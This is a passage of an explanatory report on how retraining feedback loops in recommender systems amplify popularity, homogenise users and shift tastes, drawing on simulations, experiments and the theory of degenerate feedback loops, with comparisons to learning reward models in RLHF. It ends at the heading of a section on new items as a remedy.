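# Feedback loops and exposure bias in recommender systems, and what they show about learning rewards from people

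## What does it mean for a recommender to learn from its own recommendations?

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video, a playlist or a row of products. It uses records of past behaviour to estimate what that person is likely to watch, play or buy. Much of that behaviour was itself a response to recommendations. What the system showed people last month influenced what they clicked, and its engineers use those clicks to build this month's version.

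Researchers have traced several problems to this feedback loop. Popular items can become more popular than people's liking for them justifies. Users with different tastes can end up behaving alike, and some users' tastes may change because of what the system showed them. A similar loop arises when developers train a language model on people's judgements of its answers.

### One turn of the cycle

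The core of a modern recommender is a scoring function. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write it as s(u, i, c), the expected value of recommending item i to user u in context c, which might include the hour or the device. The system scores a large set of candidates, sorts them by score and shows the top of the list.

The classic way to build such a function is matrix factorisation, which became dominant in the Netflix Prize era of 2006 to 2010, when teams competed to predict film ratings. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, typically between 20 and 100, and computes the score by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, if the lists have two numbers, one for romance and one for horror, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) get a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Training adjusts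 the numbers until the scores match the recorded responses as closely as possible. The same numbers then give a score for every pair of user and item, including the great majority in which the user has never encountered the item.

Suppose a music service scores its catalogue for a listener and shows her five albums. She plays one and ignores four, so the log gains five entries, each recording an album, the circumstances and her response. It gains nothing from her about the thousands of albums she did not see. Overnight the service refits its model to the enlarged log, and it uses the new scores to choose the next day's five albums. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, call the stages of this cycle collection, learning and serving.

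A recommender's choices shape the data on which its next version trains, which makes the cycle a feedback loop. This report calls the whole cycle the retraining loop. A weather service also retrains on new data every day, but its forecasts don't affect the temperatures that thermometers record. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) treats a system as having memory but no feedback loop if a new example would enter the training data whatever the system had decided. The paper's examples of feedback loops include hiring software that learns only about the candidates the firm hired, and lending software that learns about repayment only from people who got the loan.

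The feedback loop can be fast. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), Chen, Beutel and colleagues worked with YouTube data that arrived every several hours and came from a mixture of earlier versions of the recommender and other recommenders on the site. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for TikTok, meant to imitate production, in which a model trains on 47 consecutive slices of user activity, each time continuing from its state at the end of the previous slice. Some signals take longer to arrive. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a system, refreshed daily, that predicts how long a user will watch a given streamer over a coming period. The actual watch time is known only when that period ends, so the model always learns from somewhat older requests than the ones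 it is serving.

Most research on reducing bias in recommenders has not tested how its methods behave in a feedback loop. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) screened 347 papers for bias-reduction methods tested through repeated retraining, in simulation or on live users, and found 24. It also cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies had tested their methods on fixed data with no model updates. A method can do well on a fixed dataset and still fail after several rounds of retraining.

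### Policies, exposure and propensity

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that a recommender uses to choose what to show. The logging policy is the one that was in use when a particular set of training data was recorded. Exposure means that an item was shown to a user, whether or not the user responded. An item's propensity for a given user is the probability that the logging policy showed it to that user.

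*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the example of a streaming service whose home page has one prominent slot. In one of the paper's simulations, the catalogue holds 10,000 items. A uniform policy fills the slot at random, so every item has a propensity of one in 10,000. A personalised policy picks at random from the ten items with the highest estimated appeal to the visitor, so each of those ten has a propensity of one in ten and the other 9,990 have a propensity of zero. The uniform policy will eventually gather evidence on every item, but it mostly shows people things they do not want. The personalised policy pleases more visitors, but its log will never contain a response to any of the 9,990 from a visitor with those estimates.

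*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) separates settings where the system alone decides what people see, as with advertisements, from settings where people also choose for themselves, as when they look up a film and rate it. In the first case, an engineer who wrote the policy can read the propensities directly from it, but they have to be estimated when users do some of the choosing. Even without that complication, the YouTube team could not just log them, because several recommenders fed the same data, many were outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. Inverse propensity weighting, the main statistical correction for a skewed log, divides by these probabilities, so their accuracy matters a good deal.

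### Why an item nobody saw leaves no evidence

Ratings are scarce, because people have to take the trouble to give them, and most recommenders therefore learn from clicks, plays and purchases. A click is some sign of liking. The absence of a click is much harder to read. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, put the difficulty into one equation:

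click = exposure × relevance

Exposure and relevance are each 0 or 1, and a click is their product, so a click occurs only if the system showed the item and the item suits the user. If the system didn't show the item, the record is 0 whether the user would have loved it or hated it.

How much a missing click should change the estimate that an item suits a user depends on how likely the system was to have shown it. An item might start with a 0.5 chance of suiting the user. Under this model, if the system certainly showed the item and the user didn't click, that chance falls to zero. If the system certainly didn't show it, the chance stays at 0.5. If the probability of exposure was 1 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.497. Treating all three missing clicks as a "no" would be a serious mistake. For the unseen item it would also be circular, because the click was missing only as a result of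 the system's earlier, low estimate, which would now return to the training data as if it were the user's own verdict.

Click counts can also mislead in the other direction, by ranking a widely shown item above a more relevant one. In the same model, the probability of a click is the probability of exposure times the probability of relevance. An item with a 90 per cent chance of exposure that suits 20 per cent of users gets clicks from 18 per cent of them, while an item with a 10 per cent chance of exposure that suits 80 per cent of users gets clicks from 8 per cent.

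The equation simplifies in two ways. It treats clicks as more reliable than they are, since people click on items near the top of a list partly because of their position. It also leaves out other users' responses, which can help the system predict how this user would respond to an item they never saw. Matrix factorisation relies on those responses, but it works only as well as the users resemble one another, and it has little data on an item that the policy has hidden from nearly everyone.

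Exposure bias is the error that arises because a system records responses only for the items it showed. (In research on text generation, the term refers to a different problem, in which a model trains on reference text but must then continue its own output.) Chen and Dong's survey lists several influences on exposure besides the system's previous policy, including the user's searches, friends and location, and the fact that popular items are easier to come across.

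A partial record of ratings can make worse predictions look better, as Schnabel and colleagues showed in a test on film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings so that every user had a rating for every film, then revealed about 5 per cent of them, copying people's tendency to rate mostly films they like. They compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to a number of films that deserved one, and the second made the same number of errors on films that deserved four. The second set was better, with an average error across all the ratings of 0.026 stars, against 0.102 for the first. But on the visible ratings alone it looked worse, with an error of 0.173 against 0.011. One-star ratings were rarely visible, so mistakes about them barely raised the measured error. Users did most of the selecting in this test, but the arithmetic is the same when a recommender's policy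 does it.

### What is shown, what the system estimates, and what people want

Three things can change from one round of the cycle to the next: exposure (what the system shows), the system's estimate of each user's tastes, and the tastes themselves (what a user would respond to if shown it now). Discussions of recommenders often fail to distinguish them, and in many disagreements about what recommenders do to people, the two sides are talking about different changes.

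A recommender can show the wrong items and misestimate a user's preferences even when the user's tastes stay fixed. Suppose a listener would play podcast A 50% of the time if offered it, and podcast B 60% of the time. The system starts with a correct estimate of 0.5 for A and an estimate of 0.4 for B, which is too low. It has one slot and shows the podcast with the higher estimate, which is A. The listener plays A about half the time, which confirms its estimate. The system gets no evidence about B, so it keeps showing A and is still wrong about B a year later. If its training treats the missing clicks on B as refusals, the estimate for B falls further.

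Exposure can become lopsided even when the estimates are perfect. If two songs with true appeal of 0.51 and 0.50 compete for one slot, a policy that always shows the higher-scoring song gives the first song all the exposure. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility, and that better prediction does not fix this.

Pagan and colleagues built a simulation that tests these possibilities separately. A platform has 1,000 users and one item to recommend, and it shows the item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds one half. In one version, the users' interests stay fixed, and the platform learns only from people to whom it showed the item. Its initially uninformed model soon became accurate about the more interested group of users but stayed inaccurate about the less interested group for much longer. Retraining eventually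 corrected this error, but only because noise in the data occasionally pushed the predicted interest of someone in that group above the threshold, so the platform showed them the item and learned from their response.

In another version, each recommendation pulled the user's interest towards the item and each omission pushed it away. Interest rose among users who began above one half and fell among those who began below, so the population split. The split follows from the assumed rule, so it is no evidence that real people behave this way. It does show that changing what people want, as the system did here, is different from being mistaken about what they want, as it was in the first version.

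A log of clicks may not be enough to tell whether a person's tastes have changed or the system has only changed what it offers. The share of cookery videos in someone's history would grow if they had become fonder of cooking, but also if the system had stopped offering anything else. The two cases need different remedies, because more varied exposure can correct a false estimate of someone's tastes, but if the tastes themselves have changed, it will only measure the new ones accurately. Whether the system should have changed them is a separate question. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, avoid the ambiguity by holding each simulated user's preferences constant, so that any change in behaviour must come from what the system showed.

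### Learning a reward from people's judgements

Developers of language models face a related difficulty, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, so developers have a model produce two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose. They then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, so that the answers people preferred tend to score higher. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) − r(B), and equals 1 / (1 + e^−gap). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent; if A scores 2 higher, it is about 88 per cent. The developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly,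 usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they began with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In iterative RLHF, developers repeat it, collecting fresh judgements of the newest model's answers and retraining the reward model on them, which creates a feedback loop much like the recommender's.

Recommenders and RLHF both learn from people's responses to what a system has already chosen to show them, so neither gets feedback on an album that never reached the home page or an answer that the model never produced. Recommenders came first. Methods that match users or items by similarity already dominated the field in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as De Pasquale and colleagues recount, and Amazon and later Netflix soon ran such methods on a commercial scale. RLHF became a standard way of training language models only in the early 2020s.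 The two techniques have begun to appear in the same product. *TAGR* (2026) describes the system that selects live-stream advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, for more than 400 million daily users. Its reward model scores candidates drawn from the current policy by their likely engagement and commercial value, and these scores help to train the recommender. Both models keep updating from the same stream of user responses.

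## How does retraining make popular items more popular when tastes stay the same?

Popularity amplification occurs when retraining raises an item's share of exposure further than users' tastes justify. A song's share of a music service's recommendations can also grow simply because people like it, and the two kinds of growth are hard to separate in a real log. They are easier to separate in a model where tastes never change. Two items and a simple rule for choosing between them are enough to produce amplification.

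### Early clicks and lasting shares

Suppose a service has two songs, A and B, that listeners like equally, and each song starts with one click. The service shows each visitor one song, picked at random in proportion to past clicks. Each click adds one to that song's count.

The first new click is equally likely to go to either song. If it goes to A, A has two of the three clicks, so the next click goes to A with a probability of 2/3. The chance that A gets both of the first two new clicks is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. By symmetry, B also gets both with a probability of 1/3, so the chance that they get one each is 1/3 too. Every split remains equally likely however many clicks follow. After 100 new clicks, for example, A is as likely to have received 3 of them as 50 or 97. In the long run, A's share of exposure settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One of the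 songs ends up with more than three quarters of the exposure half the time, and with more than nine tenths one time in five.

Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, after George Pólya's model of drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. A's share settles because each click matters less than the one before. The first new click moves it from 1/2 to either 1/3 or 2/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The rule doesn't favour either song in advance, but the effect of early luck is permanent. Someone who later saw in the log that A had 90 per cent of the clicks might well conclude that people preferred it.

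Retraining also exaggerates real differences in appeal. Suppose listeners click A 50 per cent of the time when they see it, and B 60 per cent. Ignoring luck, B has about 4,000 clicks by the time A has 1,000. B is 20 per cent more appealing but gets four times the exposure, and its lead keeps growing.

### How the better item can vanish

When listeners like both songs equally, A and B get clicks at the same rate whenever the service shows them, so the log contains the evidence that would correct the mistake. A more careful service might therefore compare the songs' average clicks per showing instead of their total clicks, but that creates a different problem.

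The click rates are still 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The service shows each song once, and from then on it always shows the one with the better average. The probability that A gets a click on its first showing and B does not is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A's average is then 1 and B's is 0. As in the previous section's podcast example, the service never shows the better song again, because A's average falls towards 0.5 but can't reach zero once A has a click.

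The total chance of getting stuck on the worse song, A, is higher than 20 per cent, because neither song may get a click on its first showing. That has another 20 per cent chance of happening, and it leaves the songs tied at zero. If the service breaks ties at random, the first song to get a click then keeps the slot for good, and that song is A about 45 per cent of the time. This raises the total to at least 29 per cent.

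Here a single unlucky showing produces the low estimate, which in the podcast example was there from the start. The service can correct the estimate by occasionally showing B despite its score, which engineers call exploration. If the service picked a song at random for one visitor in a hundred, B would have about 1,000 showings after 200,000 visits, more than enough to reveal its higher click rate.

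### A community whose tastes never change

Real recommenders rank thousands of items and infer the appeal of one item from responses to others, which might help an item recover from an unlucky start. Chaney and colleagues tested several standard methods on simulated communities of 100 users. Each user has a fixed utility for each item, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the user would get out of it. The system has no access to these numbers, and users know them only approximately.

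In every round, each user picks one item that they have not had before. They choose the item with the highest score, which is its known utility (how much they expect to like it) multiplied by n^−0.8, where n is its place in the list. An item in tenth place scores only about 16 per cent of its known utility, so an item with a utility of 0.2 at the top of the list beats a perfect one in tenth place.

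Chaney and colleagues compared six algorithms. One recommends the most popular items, one matches items' attributes to the user's past choices (content filtering), one follows the choices of the user's friends (social filtering), and one uses matrix factorisation. The other two are benchmarks. One orders items randomly, and the other orders them by true utility, an "ideal" ordering that no real system could produce. They averaged the results of each simulation over ten random seeds.

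They also compared two training schedules, each lasting 100 rounds. Under single training, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the system trained once, and the simulation ran for another 50 rounds. Under repeated training, this start-up period lasted ten rounds, and the system then retrained on all the data so far in each of the remaining 90. The paper mentions 1,000 time intervals at one point, but this is probably a slip for 1,000 items, since ten new items arrive in each round.

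To measure how alike users had become, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They then computed the Jaccard index of the pair's histories, which is the number of items both had chosen divided by the number either had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 10 in common score 10/90, or 0.11. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. Homogenisation here means that users' behaviour becomes more alike than their tastes would make it, so it is measured as the overlap beyond what the same two users would have had with ideal recommendations.

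When the algorithms were trained only once, users became slightly more similar than ideal, then drifted back to the ideal level. With repeated training, every algorithm except the random one pushed similarity above the ideal level, and the excess kept growing over the rounds without matching gains in utility for users. The result also held for users paired at random. Among these pairs, the popularity algorithm homogenised users most and content filtering least, with matrix factorisation and social filtering in between.

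The two schedules differ in more than retraining, since the one with repeated training has a shorter start-up and a longer period of recommendations. A system that trains once also recommends only items that existed when it was trained, and users who never repeat an item soon run out of its top choices, which may be why the effect faded. Still, the excess was shrinking with a single training and growing with repeated training, and it isn't obvious that a longer run would make the shrinking excess grow.

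The users who lost the most utility compared with ideal recommendations generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. This correlation across simulated users doesn't prove that the overlap caused the loss. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes are most at risk, because a model that describes everyone with a short list of numbers may describe such people badly.

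Homogenisation also differs from concentration on hits. Small groups of users can converge on different niches, which makes users within each group more alike without creating hits. Chaney and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same amount of use and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. Matrix factorisation and content filtering made users alike to a comparable degree, but consumption was spread less evenly across items under matrix factorisation.

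Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from about a million real ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,706 films. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, let simulated users pick from its lists, and added the picks to the data. With all three algorithms, the recommended films became more popular on average, and a smaller part of the catalogue appeared in anyone's recommendations. The viewing profiles of men and women grew more alike. The profiles of women, who had supplied about a quarter of the ratings, changed more from their starting point than those of men. Mansoury and colleagues note that the system's record of people's tastes changed, but the tastes themselves did not.

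They also give a simple argument for why the loop amplifies popularity. If recommended films are more popular on average than the films in the log, every round of accepted recommendations raises the log's average. Suppose a log of 1,000,000 ratings gains 10,000 more, all for films whose popularity is 500 ratings above the log's average. That average rises by 10,000 × 500 / 1,010,000, or about 5 ratings, and the next model learns from data slightly more concentrated on popular films. The argument assumes that the recommender keeps favouring films more popular than those in its data. Many recommenders do this, but they don't have to. The simulation also made amplification easy, because its users chose films only by their position in the list and ignored whether the films suited them.

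### More variety for each person, less for everyone together

Newer simulations use records of what people bought or played, and let simulated users ignore the recommender. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon purchase histories that American customers had volunteered to researchers. Their simulation covers 2,191 shoppers and 1,561 product categories, and the recommender retrains every month for two years. They varied the adoption rate, which is the probability that a shopper picks from the recommender's list of 20 instead of choosing unaided.

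As adoption rose from 0 to 1, each shopper's purchases became more evenly spread, and the average individual Gini fell by 11 to 35 per cent, depending on the algorithm. Most of that change came from medium and heavy buyers. But for most algorithms, total purchases became more concentrated. The largest change came from LightGCN, a neural network that uses the graph of who bought what. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the other categories gained almost nothing in two years. The average overlap between shoppers more than doubled.

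NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, was the exception. It was the most accurate system compared, and at full adoption it left total purchases about as concentrated as they would have been without recommendations. The overlap between different shoppers' purchases fell by as much as a third.

Each person's purchases can become more varied while purchases as a whole become more concentrated. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) explains this with four users and four items. At first, one user consumes only A, one only B, one only C and one only D. Then a recommender leads all four to consume A and B. Each user now consumes two items instead of one, but no one consumes C or D, and the Gini coefficient across the four items has risen from 0 to 0.5. Concentration increases when different people try the same items, even if each person tries more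 items than before.

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had already shown that this was possible. They point out that it surprises consumers, who often find that recommendations help them discover new products. The consumers can be right, but a shopper who discovers a product this way doesn't see that the system has recommended it to everyone else.

In the Amazon simulation, though, the gain in individual variety means less than it seems to, because Barlacchi and colleagues measured how evenly a shopper's purchases were spread across the categories that the shopper had already bought from. A shopper who bought only coffee and vitamins, in equal amounts, would get the highest possible score for variety.

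Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues later revised their finding in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (2026). They ran a similar simulation on Amazon purchases and on listening records from the music site Last.fm, this time tracking individual variety from month to month. At any fixed adoption rate, individual variety fell steadily for every algorithm in both datasets. The earlier gain had come from comparing the final month across populations with different adoption rates. Populations that relied more on the recommender started with more varied consumption, but their variety then fell too.

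This narrowing happened at every adoption rate, even when shoppers mostly chose for themselves, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulation assumes that people choosing unaided tend to pick what they have bought before and what is already popular, which causes some narrowing by itself.

Concentration depended on the market as well as the algorithm. On the Amazon data, an algorithm called SpectralCF raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. The changes were mild on the music data, where the average overlap between listeners rose by at most 15 per cent. The most popular music gained plays, but mainly from people who already listened to it. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker convergence partly to sparser data, since music listeners had far more to choose from and their histories initially overlapped less.

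### Restaurants that drop out of the data

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of retraining more cleanly in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, a simulation of Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They ran each algorithm in two versions, one that retrained every week and one that trained only once, and kept everything else the same. They used the phone-location records of 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each city, kept the residents' real schedules and changed only where they went on food trips. The recommender could suggest only places within a realistic distance that still had room that week.

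After almost three years of weekly retraining, between 21 and 71 per cent of food venues had no visits from the simulated residents, depending on the city and the algorithm. When the system trained only once, the share was between 5 and 30 per cent. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of the loss of visited venues under every algorithm. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks when the system trained once, but kept growing when it retrained.

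Venues disappear for a similar reason to the better song in the earlier example. The system trains on the previous four months of visits, so a venue that gets no visits in that time drops out of the recommendations. In the main version of the simulation, residents follow every recommendation, so nobody can come across the venue by chance and bring it back into the data. Real people also find restaurants by walking past them or hearing about them from friends, which would presumably keep many of those restaurants in the recommendations. A venue that gets no visits in the simulation could still be in business, because the simulated residents are only a small sample of each city.

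The share of venues left unvisited depended heavily on the algorithm. A method that recommends places where similar people go left between 62 and 71 per cent of venues unvisited, the most in every city. A method that recommends venues similar to those a person already visits left between 21 and 41 per cent unvisited, the fewest in every city. The losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that started with few visits, and somewhat heavier in poorer neighbourhoods than in richer ones.

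Weng and colleagues also tried a remedy in Boston, which was to raise the scores of venues that few residents had visited recently. This cut the number of unvisited venues by 54 to 75 per cent. It also lowered the recommender's accuracy at predicting past visits by 11 to 15 per cent. A company that judged its recommender only by that kind of accuracy would reject the change, because the benefit appears only after people act on the new recommendations and the system learns from the result. (Inverse propensity weighting, the subject of a later section, changes how the system learns from the log instead of what it shows.)

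### Experiments on real customers

Simulated users behave as their designers assume, so the results need checking against real customers. A few companies have run randomised experiments on concentration and variety, comparing recommendations with no recommendations, or one kind of recommender with another. None of the experiments described here compared a recommender that retrained with an identical one that did not, so they provide only indirect evidence about retraining.

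*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) analysed a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of a large North American retailer. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Most users saw no recommendations. Two smaller groups, of roughly 137,000 and 125,000 people, saw panels of products that other customers had bought or viewed along with the one on the screen. The system recalculated its recommendations every three days.

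Purchases were more concentrated in both groups that saw recommendations than in the group that saw none, and the effect was stronger when the recommendations were based on purchases instead of views. In the purchase-based group, the top product subcategory accounted for 5.6 per cent of purchases and the top five for 14.5 per cent, compared with 2.2 and 10.0 per cent in the group without recommendations. Sales of less popular products rose, but sales of popular products rose more, so the less popular products lost market share.

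These results agree with the simulations about concentration, but they offer less support for a rise in individual variety. Lee and Hosanagar found no reliable change in how varied each person's purchases were across the whole shop, although variety rose for films. Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, which left little variety to measure. Some of the data suggest that people explored more, but in the same directions as one another. The five biggest subcategories each shared buyers with an average of about 52 other subcategories in the purchase-based group, compared with 36 in the group without recommendations.

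The retailer's system did retrain, but it had little opportunity to learn from the effects of its own recommendations, because it trained on data from the entire website and more than three quarters of the users in the experiment saw no recommendations. The increase in concentration therefore probably came mostly from the recommendations themselves rather than from the feedback loop. The experiment also couldn't establish how much of the increase went beyond what tastes justify, because sales records don't include customers' opinions of products they never came across.

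Other experiments have given mixed results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes two by Matt and colleagues at an online music store. In the first, collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar customers chose, made sales more diverse than they were without recommendations, but in the follow-up it made them less diverse. Random recommendations increased diversity in both experiments.

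An experiment at Spotify contradicts both parts of the retail pattern. Holtz and colleagues studied 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in 2019, the app showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts to try. One group saw podcasts that a neural network had chosen to suit their taste in music. The other saw the podcasts most popular with people of their age, gender and country.

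The personalised shelf increased podcast listening by about 29 per cent. Among people who played at least one podcast, it reduced the variety of categories each person heard by 11.5 per cent, as measured by entropy, which rises when someone spreads their listening across more categories. Holtz and colleagues estimated that variety fell even among people who would have listened anyway, which suggests that the drop didn't come only from the new listeners personalisation attracted, who might have had narrower interests to begin with. Listening as a whole became less concentrated, and the Gini coefficient for the top 1,000 podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642.

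Much of the disagreement probably comes from the experiments' different comparisons. The retailer compared its recommender with a page that had no recommendations, while Spotify compared its own with a list of hits. Almost any personalised list would spread listening more widely than a list of hits. Spotify also fixed both sets of recommendations before the experiment began and never updated them, so no feedback loop could operate. Spotify's experiment shows that personalisation does not always concentrate demand, but it is not evidence against the simulations in which retraining does so.

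The personalised shelf also affected listening elsewhere in the app, where both groups saw the same things. People in the personalised group played about 10 per cent more podcasts there, and those podcasts were slightly less varied. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so the recommendations may not have changed what people wanted.

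## What happens if being shown things changes what people want?

Hearing a song ten times may make a listener like it more or grow tired of it. Neither could happen in most of the simulations described so far, because the researchers fixed their users' tastes in advance. Any problems came from what the system showed or what it estimated. If recommendations also change people's tastes, the system keeps altering what it is meant to measure.

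In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind worked out when this disturbance has no limit. They gave narrow meanings to two popular terms. An echo chamber is the strengthening or weakening of a person's interest through repeated exposure, and a filter bubble is the recommender's selection of limited content. Under these definitions, either can occur without the other.

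### Interest that feeds on itself

The model follows one user. At step t, the user's interest in item a is a number, μ_t(a), which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if the user dislikes it, with no upper or lower limit. The system shows a few items, the user clicks on some of them, and the user's interests may change before step t + 1.

In the version Jiang and colleagues simulated, the probability of a click is 1 / (1 + e^−μ), the same curve that reward models use to turn a gap in scores into a probability. A click changes the user's interest in the item by a small amount, δ(a), and seeing the item without clicking changes it by −δ(a).

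When δ is positive, likes and dislikes both tend to grow. Suppose δ is 0.01 and the user's interest is 1. The user clicks 73 per cent of the time, so the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or roughly +0.005. For a user whose interest is −1, it is roughly −0.005.

Jiang and colleagues call a user's interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. The distance moved is ‖μ_t − μ_0‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes across all items. Under weak degeneracy, this distance eventually exceeds any limit but may later fall back below it (lim sup ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ with probability 1). Under strong degeneracy, it eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it (lim ‖μ_t − μ_0‖ = ∞ with probability 1).

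Two theorems give conditions for this to happen to a single item that the system shows over and over without end. The change in interest at each showing is f(μ_t, ξ_t), where ξ_t is fresh random noise. Let F(μ, 0) be the probability that interest does not rise when it stands at μ. Theorem 1 requires some threshold μ° for which

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ°, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ°.

It also requires F to be continuous at these points, which rules out a positive chance of exactly no change. Together, these conditions mean that interest above the threshold always has some chance of rising further, and interest below it always has some chance of falling further. Interest is then weakly degenerate. The proof works because, within any bounded range, interest has a fixed minimum chance of making a run of moves long enough to leave the range. If the system keeps showing the item forever, such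 a run must eventually occur.

Theorem 2 adds two conditions. No single step may be larger than some constant c, and for some ε > 0, the average change must be above ε whenever interest is high enough and below −ε whenever it is low enough. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, which is strong degeneracy.

Jiang and colleagues call the conditions of Theorem 1 very mild, and even an item people tire of can meet them. If δ is negative, each click lowers interest and each refusal raises it. People who love the item become less interested and people who dislike it become more interested, so interest tends to stay near zero. But a further rise is always possible, so given unlimited time, interest will eventually pass any limit by chance. With steps of 0.01, even reaching an interest of 5 would take far longer than any person or service will last. Weak degeneracy in this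 sense is therefore not a practical worry, though strong degeneracy is.

### The sign of one number

The appendix to the same paper has a simpler version with no randomness, in which each showing changes interest by the rule

μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b.

Here k is how strongly present interest feeds back on itself, and b is a push that is the same at every showing. If b is zero, interest after t showings is μ_0 × (1 + k)^t.

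Suppose a listener begins with a slight liking for a genre, μ_0 = 0.2, which gives a click probability of 0.55. If k is 0.05, each showing increases the liking by 5 per cent. After fifty showings, it is 0.2 × 1.05^50, or about 2.29, and the click probability is 0.91. A second listener, whom the system treats identically, starts at −0.2 and ends at −2.29, with a click probability of 0.09, even though both listeners were almost indifferent at the start.

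If k is −0.05, fifty showings shrink the first listener's interest to about 0.015, and the click probability falls to 0.504. The second listener's mild dislike fades in the same way. The sign of k therefore decides whether the loop runs away or settles. (A value below −2 would make interest swing between liking and disliking by ever larger amounts, which has no obvious human counterpart.)

When b isn't zero and k is negative, everyone's interest drifts towards −b/k, wherever it started. With k = −0.05 and b = 0.05, for example, that level is 1. When k is positive, interest above −b/k grows and interest below it falls.

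The size of k matters as much as its sign. Jiang and colleagues set aside the case k = 0, in which interest does not feed back on itself, because they say it occurs in the real world with probability zero. An exact zero is unlikely, but values close to zero may be common. If k is 0.0001, a thousand showings raise the first listener's interest from 0.2 to 0.221 and the click probability from 0.550 to 0.555. This listener still meets the definition of degenerate, just as when k is 0.05. We can only learn which value is closer to the truth by measuring real people.

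### Why accurate predictions speed the drift

Jiang and colleagues then simulated the random version of the model with different recommenders. The user's initial interest in each of the catalogue's 100 items is a random number between −1 and 1, and each item's δ is a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. The recommender shows five items at each of 5,000 steps, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

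The simplest recommender picks five items at random. The Oracle has access to the user's exact current interest in every item and shows the top five. The Optimal Oracle has access to every item's δ and shows the five items with the largest δ, regardless of the user's current interest in them.

Two more recommenders have to learn from clicks. UCB (upper confidence bound) first shows each item at least once, then ranks items by their average click rate plus a bonus that is larger for items it has shown less often. Thompson sampling keeps a range of plausible click rates for each item, draws one at random from each range and shows the five items with the highest draws.

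Users' interests changed fastest under the Optimal Oracle, by a wide margin, followed by the Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and the random recommender. Under every recommender except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

The Oracle speeds up the drift because it is accurate, which is what engineers usually want. It shows the user's favourites, the user clicks on them, the clicks strengthen the user's interest, and the same items stay at the top of the ranking. A recommender that made more mistakes would spread its recommendations across more items. The Oracle selects items only for the next click, while the Optimal Oracle selects them for their power to change the user. A later section discusses whether training could give a real system an incentive to do the same.

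When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the Oracle's estimates, interests drifted faster. Without noise, the Oracle kept showing items that started near the top. The noisy Oracle sometimes showed items with a larger δ, which then rose to the top. With more noise, the drift slowed again because the showings were spread over more of the catalogue.

The simulation's results are less general than they look. Jiang and colleagues write that, by Theorem 2, interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. That can be true only for items with a positive δ, which are roughly half of them. For the others, a click reduces interest, so the average change has the wrong sign for the theorem to apply. If clicks reduced interest in every item, interest in the Oracle's top-ranked items would fall, the Oracle would keep replacing them, and accurate prediction would produce variety.

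Second, interest has no ceiling in this model, so the speed of degeneracy includes a lot of movement that nobody could observe. An item with a δ of 0.01 that gets a click at all 5,000 showings gains 50 points of interest, but the click probability already reaches 99 per cent at an interest of 4.6.

### New items as a remedy

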